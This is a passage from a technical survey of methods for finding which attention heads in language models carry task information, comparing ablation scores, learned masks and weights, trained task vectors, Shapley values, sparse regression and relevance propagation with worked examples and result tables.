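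This agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding that AIE selects mostly different heads for examples and for instructions. But the contrastive loss keeps improving as the unwanted answers become less likely, so the gates can improve it by disrupting anything the model needs to use one prompt format. The results show that the two formats depend on partly different heads, but they don't necessarily show that those heads infer the task.

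### A mask that always keeps exactly *k* heads

With a penalty, the experimenter can't set the number of heads directly. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) fixed that number in advance in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, which studied whether models can report changes to their own internal states. They listed ten words in a prompt, added a concept vector to the residual stream at one of them, and asked the model which position had changed, or whether none had.

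To find the heads that control whether the model reports a change, they trained a mask over heads in the middle layers. Each candidate head has a trainable number $w_h$, which gives a soft score between 0 and 1:

$$s_h = \sigma(w_h / T), \qquad m_h = \mathrm{hard}(s_h) + s_h - \mathrm{stopgrad}(s_h)$$

Here $\mathrm{hard}(s_h)$ is 1 for the *k* heads with the highest scores and 0 for the rest, and stopgrad returns its input unchanged but has a gradient of zero. In the forward pass the last two terms cancel, so the model runs with exactly *k* heads replaced. In the backward pass only the $s_h$ term has a nonzero gradient, so every head receives an update, including those outside the current set. This method is called a straight-through estimator.

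Suppose *k* is 2 in the four-head example, and the current scores are 0.70 for C, 0.52 for A, 0.50 for D and 0.30 for B. The mask selects C and A. With C present, D has the strongest upward push, 0.38, against 0.20 for A. D soon overtakes A, and the mask then selects C and D, the best pair. If A had the top score instead, D would displace C, and C would then get the strong push. C and D could keep replacing each other while A stayed selected, and the mask would never select both, so a straight-through mask can also get stuck.

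The temperature *T* falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. Lowering it mainly changes how fast the scores move. Their order stays the same because *T* rescales every $w_h$ equally. A head with $w_h = 1$ has a score of 0.73 at the start and 0.99995 at the end, when the slope is close to zero. The score of a head with $w_h$ near 0 becomes more sensitive to changes in $w_h$. Lowering *T* therefore settles the scores of heads with weights far from 0, while some of those with weights near 0 can still change.

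Zou and colleagues trained separate masks for two interventions at the last token. One starts from a run with an added vector and replaces the chosen heads' outputs with those from an unchanged run, which should suppress reports. The other does the reverse, which should produce reports. The table shows how often the model gave the intended kind of answer with *k* = 32. The target is the rate in the run that supplied the outputs.

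| Model | Intended answer | Before | With 32 heads replaced | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | "None" | 37.7% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "None" | 25.3% | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | "None" | 23.8% | 80.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | A position | 10.6% | 41.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A position | 37.2% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | A position | 12.2% | 62.6% | 76.2% |

With 3–4% of each model's heads, the masks closed 85–94% of the gap when suppressing reports and 60–86% when producing them. They also transferred well to other ways of labelling the positions. Zou and colleagues trained them only on positions numbered in order, but the table's results are averages over six labelling schemes, including letters and shuffled labels.

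In Llama and Gemma, however, the search covered only 128 heads, so 32 heads is a quarter of the candidates. The trained masks pulled clearly ahead of random sets from the same layers only between 16 and 32 heads. Zou and colleagues didn't compare the masks with the 32 heads that score highest individually, so the experiment doesn't show how much joint selection helped. They tested heads one at a time to find those that control *which* position the model names, and this was enough to identify one or two heads in each model with by far the largest effects.

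The masks for suppressing and producing reports shared 16 to 18 of their 32 heads. By chance, they would share about five in Qwen and eight in the other two models. Much of the disagreement may be real, because one mask is meant to select heads whose normal output is enough to stop a report, and the other is meant to select heads that are enough to start one.

### Learning a weight for every head

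A function vector gives each chosen head a weight of 1 and every other head a weight of 0. Saglam and colleagues let the weights take any value, including negative ones. For each layer ℓ they compute

$$v_\ell^{\,t} = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

and add the result to the residual stream at that layer. For GPT-J, that makes 448 weights. They train the weights separately for each task on shuffled-label prompts, minimising the negative log-probability of the correct answer.

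They compared the learned vectors with AIE-based function vectors in GPT-J on 15 tasks. Unlike Todd and colleagues, they counted every question, including those the model gets wrong even with good examples. Each figure comes from 256 questions and has a margin of error of up to about six points.

| Task | No examples: function vector | No examples: learned weights | Shuffled examples: function vector | Shuffled examples: learned weights |
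|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 35.2% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 65.6% |
| English to French | 23.4% | 53.5% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Landmark to country | 60.9% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 76.2% |
| Person to occupation | 4.3% | 36.3% | 30.1% | 49.6% |
| Find the place name in a sentence | 37.9% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 57.4% |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 24.5% | 41.2% | 53.3% | 65.6% |

The learned weights did better than the function vector in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Part of this advantage probably comes from injecting a vector at every layer instead of at only one. Saglam and colleagues also tested in-context vectors, an earlier method that adds a separate vector at each layer but doesn't learn weights for heads. It averaged 31.1% without examples, about two-fifths of the way from the function vector's average to that of the learned weights. The methods differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough guide to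 how much the extra layers contribute.

Training also takes a lot of compute. Saglam and colleagues report about 120,000 updates per language task, each on 32 prompts, or nearly four million training passes for one task. Computing the AIE in GPT-J takes about 200,000 single-head runs for all 18 tasks.

The weights provide little information about the heads. They always lay between −3 and 3, and plotting them showed no meaningful pattern. Saglam and colleagues suggest that any structure may be too subtle to see. A simpler explanation is that they drew the starting weights from a standard normal distribution, which puts 99.7% of values in that range, and used no penalty to pull the weights towards zero. If a head has no effect on the answer, its weight stays at its random starting value, so a large final weight isn't evidence that the head matters. Adding such a penalty would make the weights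 easier to interpret.

### Training the vector and choosing no heads

The experimenter can also skip the heads and train the vector directly, as Fu and colleagues did for visual relations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, argue that choosing heads one at a time is suboptimal because it ignores how their effects depend on one another. (They describe the usual test as ablation, although it restores heads.) Their alternative is to find the vector θ that minimises

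$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

on questions without examples, with the model frozen. They added it to the last token of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 of 32 and averaged accuracy over seven tasks. The trained vector reached 83.5%, compared with 37.3% for a function vector and just under 80% for ordinary prompts with eight examples. Layer 16 is rather late for a function vector, but the trained vector did better at every layer they tried.

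A trained vector has far more freedom than a weighted sum of heads. In one layer of GPT-J, Saglam and colleagues' weighted sum can produce only combinations of 16 average head outputs, whereas a trained vector can point anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space, including directions that the model never produces when it processes examples. Its success shows only that later layers can use such a vector, not that in-context learning works that way.

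Some of the trained vectors seem to encode the possible answers more than the task. When Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on one true-or-false task to six other tasks, it scored 46% on the task that used the same two labels and close to zero on the rest. Vectors trained for late layers also corresponded directly to answer words.

A trained vector is no longer linked to the heads that supply the task information. Yang and colleagues identify important heads after training by multiplying the size of each head's output by the slope of the correct answer's probability with respect to that output. Removing the top 10% of heads after the injection layer hurt performance far more than removing random ones. But these heads read the vector, so they help explain how the model uses the task information once it is there, while the heads in a function vector are supposed to explain where that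 information comes from.

Five training runs on the same task gave trained vectors that pointed in similar directions, though less so in some models than in others. This can happen even when the choice of heads differs between runs, because different sets of heads can add up to similar vectors.

### Why the best set need not be unique

If several heads can provide the same total, the loss doesn't determine which of them does. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* proves that training its three-head model from small random weights puts nearly all of each feature into a single head, and that each head is equally likely to get it. Two training runs can therefore produce models that make the same predictions but use different heads.

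The same proof shows how a head can help one task and harm another. The model learns two tasks, one that needs a feature with weight *a* and one that should ignore it. The best compromise is a weight of *a*/2, which leaves an error of *a*²/4 on each task. With probability 4/9, the head that carries this feature carries neither of the two features that the tasks need separately. In that case, removing the head cuts the error to zero on the task that should ignore the feature and raises it to *a*² on the other.

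This theorem concerns how training divides the work, and that division is fixed once the model is trained. But a similar ambiguity arises when gates are fitted to a finished model. Suppose three heads each add 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, and anything beyond a total of 1.0 doesn't help. Any two heads are enough. Setting all three gates to 2/3 works equally well and incurs the same penalty if the penalty is on the sum of the gates. A penalty on the number of open gates rules out this solution, but the three possible pairs are still equally good, and more data won't distinguish them.

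In this example, the model needs at least two of the heads to do the task, but no head belongs to every best set, so a list of the heads that appear in every fit would be empty. A head's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Heads that can substitute for each other in this way may also be why so few were facilitating in all ten of Nam and colleagues' syntax fits.

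## Scores that take other heads into account

A score can reflect how a head works with other heads while still giving each head a single number. The experimenter can measure the head many times while varying the other heads, then average the results. The experimenter can also use gradients, which trace a small change in one head's output through the rest of the network.

### The Shapley value

Suppose an experimenter restores all the heads one by one in a random order and records how much each head adds when its turn comes. A head's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. For a set *N* of *n* heads, the value of head *i* is

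$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the heads in *S* come before *i*.

In the four-head example, A and B duplicate each other, C and D depend on each other, and the effects of the two pairs add. The four heads can be added in 24 orders. In half of them, A comes before B and adds 0.20. In the other half, B is already in place and A adds only 0.03. A's average contribution is therefore 0.115.

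| Head | Gain if its partner is absent | Gain if its partner is present | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.115 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The four values add up to 0.61, the gain from restoring all four heads. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, because the contributions in any one order do.

The top two heads are now C and D, the best pair. But the ranking is wrong for an experimenter who wants a single head, since C alone gains 0.02 while A alone gains 0.20.

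The two middle columns show the results of restoring a head alone and of removing it from the full set. When heads interact only in pairs, the Shapley value is the midpoint of these two results, so two measurements per head are enough. This shortcut fails when more than two heads interact. For example, if either of two pairs is enough for the whole task, all four heads score zero on both tests, but each has a Shapley value of a quarter of the total gain.

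The Banzhaf value is similar to the Shapley value but gives every set of other heads the same weight. The two are equal when heads interact only in pairs, which is why the random search gave the same four numbers when it drew each head with probability 0.5. If three heads produce a gain only when all three are present, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 of the gain but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, because a quarter of the sets of other heads contain both of the other two.

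Shapley values can also rank duplicate heads too high or too low. If two heads are exact duplicates, and including either or both adds 0.30, each gets 0.15, so they outrank two independent heads worth 0.10 each. Choosing both duplicates gains 0.30, while choosing one duplicate and one independent head gains 0.40. With ten exact duplicates, each gets only 0.03, so ten independent heads worth 0.05 each would fill a top-ten list, although replacing one of them with a duplicate would raise the list's value from 0.50 to 0.75.

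### Regression on random removals

Exact Shapley values for GPT-J's 448 heads would require the value of every possible set. A cheaper approach is to switch off random sets of heads, record the model's performance each time, and fit a formula that predicts performance from the list of missing heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use

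$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Each row of Φ describes one run, with a 1 for every head that is off and a 0 for every other head. The number $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing head *j*, and ε is everything the formula leaves out, including all interactions. They find *x* with a method called the lasso, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

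over *M* runs. The penalty sets most of the effects to zero, so the method can work with fewer runs than there are heads. If effects add and only *k* of *N* heads matter, the theory of compressed sensing puts the number of runs needed in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$. For five heads out of 1,024, that expression is about 27.

Bair and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B by zeroing the five heads it ranked highest. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for maths, code and rhyming, and the percentage drop in the number of swear words for swearing.

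| Task | Greedy search | Heads removed one at a time | Regression | Regression, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 18.3 |

Greedy search took 5,120 evaluations of the model, removing heads one at a time took 1,024, and the regression took 100 or 200. The regression's actual saving is smaller, because Bair and colleagues tried several settings to choose the number of runs and the share of heads to remove. Trying all nine combinations that they recommend as a starting point would take 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. The regression results in their comparison are also better than the regression's average over three seeds on all four tasks.

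Greedy search did the most damage on every task. It tests each new head with the chosen ones already off, so it can find a head that matters only when its duplicate is off too. The extra damage compared with testing each head on its own is small for maths and code and could be noise. The differences of 28 points for swearing and 16 for rhyming are less likely to be noise, although the swearing test has only 12 prompts.

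The meaning of a regression coefficient depends on how many other heads are switched off. With half of them off, it estimates the Banzhaf value. Bair and colleagues switched off only 1% to 5% of the heads at a time, so their coefficients are close to the effect of removing one head from an intact model. At a removal rate of 2%, A would score 0.03 and C would score 0.37 in the four-head example. Two particular duplicates would both be off in one run out of 2,500, so a regression on 100 runs would almost certainly have no data on the effect of removing both.

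The lower places on the list are unstable. With 100 evaluations, the regression recovered on average only a third of the five heads that did the most damage when removed one at a time, and with 300 it recovered just over half. For maths, two heads in layers 15 and 16 account for most of the damage, and turning both off causes a drop of 35 points. A five-head list can therefore work well even if the other three heads are partly arbitrary.

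### Predicting the effect of removing a group

Additive scores can be much more accurate when components are measured in varied combinations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested this mainly on image classifiers. In one of them, ResNet-50, they treated the 22,720 convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors, as the components. For each image, they zeroed random sets of 5% of the filters, 100,000 times in all. They recorded the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit of any other class, and fitted one coefficient per filter.

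They then added up the coefficients to predict the effect of new random removals. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual results, compared with 0.34 when the scores came from removing one filter at a time. Both methods add up one number per filter, so the improvement comes from how they obtained the numbers.

A correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation. Interactions probably explain part of the rest, as does estimation error, since the regression had fewer than five runs per coefficient. Accuracy also depends on how closely the new removals resemble the ones used for fitting. When Shah and colleagues raised the share of missing filters in a smaller classifier from the original 10% to 15%, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68. This matters for function vectors because restoring ten heads in a prompt that lacks the task differs greatly from removing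 a few heads from a working model.

### Every subset of five heads

A group of five heads has 31 non-empty subsets, few enough to test them all. Quirke (June 2026) did this in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer* for three language models with seven to eight billion parameters. The prompts were short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times, with factual questions as a control. Quirke ranked heads by how much more removing them damaged answers to one kind of question than to any other, then took the top five for each kind.

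Quirke describes the effects within these groups as "mostly additive". We can roughly check this using the published figures for questions about digits, such as whether a number is odd or prime. Losses are measured as drops in the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Model | Sum of the five separate losses | Loss with all five removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.631 | 0.545 | 0.86 |
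| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.718 | 0.543 | 0.76 |

The sum of the separate losses is a fair approximation of the joint loss here, though it is too high each time. Complementary heads would produce this overestimate, and so would heads that perform successive steps of one process. But each head was chosen for these groups because removing it alone caused a loss. A head with a working duplicate would rarely be chosen this way, so the groups mostly exclude redundant heads, which would make the joint loss larger than the sum.

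Quirke also tried to identify the important heads by removing random sets of heads, first 256 sets of 32 and then 1,024 sets of eight. In a model with 1,024 heads, both designs remove each head about eight times, but the second removes fewer other heads at the same time. This method found the dominant arithmetic head in Qwen and the top digit head in Llama, but it did not recover every top-five group. Most heads ranked below first had small effects, which are hard to detect when many other heads are missing.

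Quirke's main experiment raises a different problem with using removal scores to build a function vector. Eight of the heads and groups mattered mainly while the model was reading the prompt. Quirke copied their outputs from a prompt asking for one computation, such as the largest number, into a prompt asking for another, such as the smallest. None of the eight carried over the specific computation. Some made the first prompt's answer more likely, but comparable copies between prompts asking for the same computation had just as large an effect.

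This test is harder than the usual one for function vectors, because the receiving prompt already specifies a different task. Still, the result suggests that a head can be necessary for a task without its output being able to induce that task in another prompt. Selecting heads by the effect of removing them could therefore give the wrong heads for a function vector, even if the score accounted perfectly for interactions between heads.

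### Adding interactions to the regression

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) account for the interactions between heads that a lasso treats as noise. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 231 multiple-choice questions about US history, using 120 for fitting and the rest for testing. Each experiment covered the 96 heads in a group of three layers near the start, middle or end of the model.

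For each group of layers, they switched off 5,000 random sets of heads, each about half of the 96, and measured accuracy each time. This took around two and a half hours on one data-centre chip. They then trained a series of decision trees to predict accuracy from which heads were left on, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that splits on one head and then on another can represent an interaction between them. They extracted the largest single and joint effects from the trees and solved for the set of heads with the highest predicted accuracy.

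At every level of pruning tested, the chosen sets gave higher accuracy on new questions than sets that a lasso chose from the same measurements. They also beat the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. This is direct evidence that accounting for interactions between heads can improve the choice of a set, although the aim was to keep a model working with fewer heads, not to transfer a task.

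Interactions between heads, particularly heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. Some of these interactions may come from the procedure. After switching heads off, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining outputs in that layer to compensate, so each head's contribution depended on how many other heads in the layer were still on. This alone would make two heads in the same layer seem to interact.

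Bair and colleagues argue that they don't need to account for interactions between heads for their purpose. On maths questions, removing five heads that their regression found with 300 evaluations cut accuracy by 41.1 points. Removing heads that Butler and colleagues' method found with 500 evaluations cut it by 41.9 points. But Bair and colleagues ran that method with a tenth of its original number of evaluations and limited its search to 96 heads.

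The two results are compatible. With 1% to 5% of heads missing, the model stays close to its normal state, and adding up the heads' separate effects can approximate their combined effect well. Interactions between heads can matter much more when half of the heads in three layers are missing.

A formula can also fit well overall but make large errors on small sets. Across all 16 sets in the four-head example, the best additive formula explains 72% of the variation in the gain. But it predicts a gain of 0.15 for C alone, when the actual gain is 0.02, and 0.07 for A alone, when the actual gain is 0.20. Function vectors use small sets, so a formula's accuracy on sets with half the heads is weak evidence of how well it would choose small sets.

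### Scores from gradients

A gradient estimates the effect of a change without making it. Let $\delta_h = \bar a_h^{\,t} - a_h(\tilde p)$ be the change in a head's output when the experimenter restores it in a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$. The first-order estimate of its effect is

$$f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y] \;\approx\; \nabla_{a_h} f(\tilde p)[y] \cdot \delta_h$$

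One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every head. The estimate is good when the answer's probability changes roughly linearly as a head's output moves towards its average. It can be poor if the probability levels off or starts to change only after a threshold.

For a set of heads restored together, the expansion continues:

$$v(S) \approx \sum_{h \in S} \nabla_{a_h} f \cdot \delta_h + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{h,k \in S} \delta_h^{\top} H_{hk}\, \delta_k + \dots$$

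where $H_{hk}$ describes how the slope for head *h* changes when head *k*'s output changes. The terms with two different heads are the pair interactions. A first-order score leaves them out.

The slope still depends on the state of the other heads during that run. Suppose *c* and *d* run from 0 to 1 as the experimenter restores C and D, and the gain is 0.02*c* + 0.02*d* + 0.36*cd*. The slope for C is 0.02 when D is missing and 0.38 when D is fully restored. A gradient therefore resembles a restoration score if it comes from a shuffled-label prompt and a removal score if it comes from a working prompt. Averaging the slope while both heads go from missing to fully restored gives 0.20, which is C's Shapley value. Under this formula, a few backward passes at different stages of restoration would be enough to calculate it.

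Shah and colleagues tried two existing methods that average gradients, and both poorly predicted the effects of removing groups of components. But these methods average over changes to the input image, not over the restoration of components, so the result doesn't rule out the approach described here.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the model's score for an answer among the components that contributed to it, working backwards through the layers. Pham and colleagues used a version for transformers that changes only the backward pass. It treats the scaling factor in a normalisation layer as a constant, which removes one source of noise in ordinary gradients. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If the model computes 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its ordinary gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. Halving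 the gradients credits each with 3, so the total matches the result of 6.

They scored heads on prompts that describe the task in words. Within each instruction, they marked by hand the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". To find them, they deleted words until any further deletion would have left the task undefined. A head's score is the total positive relevance of its attention from the last token to the marked words:

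$$\rho_h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\big(R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y),\, 0\big)$$

Here *J* is the set of marked tokens, $A^h_{S,j}$ is the weight that head *h* gives to token *j* from the last token *S*, and *R* is that weight's relevance to the answer *y*. A head scores high if its attention to the task description supports the correct answer.

This is the ranking that raised accuracy by up to 19.4 percentage points over AIE. With one list of heads for all tasks, it did better in all three models and with both injection methods. It was also about 500 times as fast on average:

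| Model | Prompts per minute, AIE | Prompts per minute, relevance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.57 | 1,542 | 337 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.63 | 1,308 | 803 times |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.96 | 1,168 | 394 times |

These figures don't include the time people spent marking instructions. The two rankings gave mostly different heads, and the heads they shared were in the middle layers.

### Why the relevance ranking did better

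Pham and colleagues suggest that relevance propagation chooses better heads than AIE because it captures interactions between components, while AIE tests each head in isolation. Their own results give a reason to doubt this explanation. When they chose a separate list of heads for each task, AIE did about as well as relevance propagation, even though it still tested each head in isolation. If ignoring interactions were AIE's main weakness, it should still have done worse.

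Relevance propagation's advantage seems to depend on sharing one list of heads across tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, capitalisation and translation worked to a meaningful degree only when relevance propagation chose the shared heads. Tasks where single heads have large effects can crowd out heads that other tasks need from a shared AIE list. Relevance propagation is meant to find heads that read task descriptions, which may be more similar across tasks.

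The hand-marked words are another possible explanation, because the relevance method uses them to identify which part of the prompt matters. AIE doesn't use this information, since its test prompts replace the whole instruction with random tokens. A fairer comparison would replace only the marked words in the AIE test, or add up relevance over every word of the instruction. Heads could also rank differently just because the prompts differ, since relevance is computed on a prompt that contains the instruction and AIE on one that doesn't.

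The formula reflects some joint effects. It splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors, as the Shapley value would if the product were zero whenever either factor was missing. But these factors are quantities such as an attention weight and the vector it multiplies, not the outputs of two chosen heads. The method then sums relevance separately for each head, with no explicit term for any pair. Pham and colleagues propose using Shapley values to investigate why their ranking works better, which would test their explanation more directly.

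### What one number per head leaves out

Many different patterns of interaction must produce the same scores, because GPT-J has over 200 times as many pairs of heads as heads. For example, four independent heads worth 0.115, 0.095, 0.20 and 0.20 have the same Shapley values as A, B, C and D. But the third of these heads is worth 0.20 alone, ten times what C alone is worth in the original example.

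A ranking also produces nested sets, because the top two heads always include the top one. The best sets may not be nested, as the four-head example shows, and then no scoring method can produce a ranking that gives the best set at every size.

A score also can't identify which other head a head needs. Suppose C has an effect only together with D, another head E has an effect only together with F, and each pair is worth 0.40. All four heads have a Shapley value of 0.20, so an experimenter who takes two from the top of the list could pick C and E, which do nothing together.
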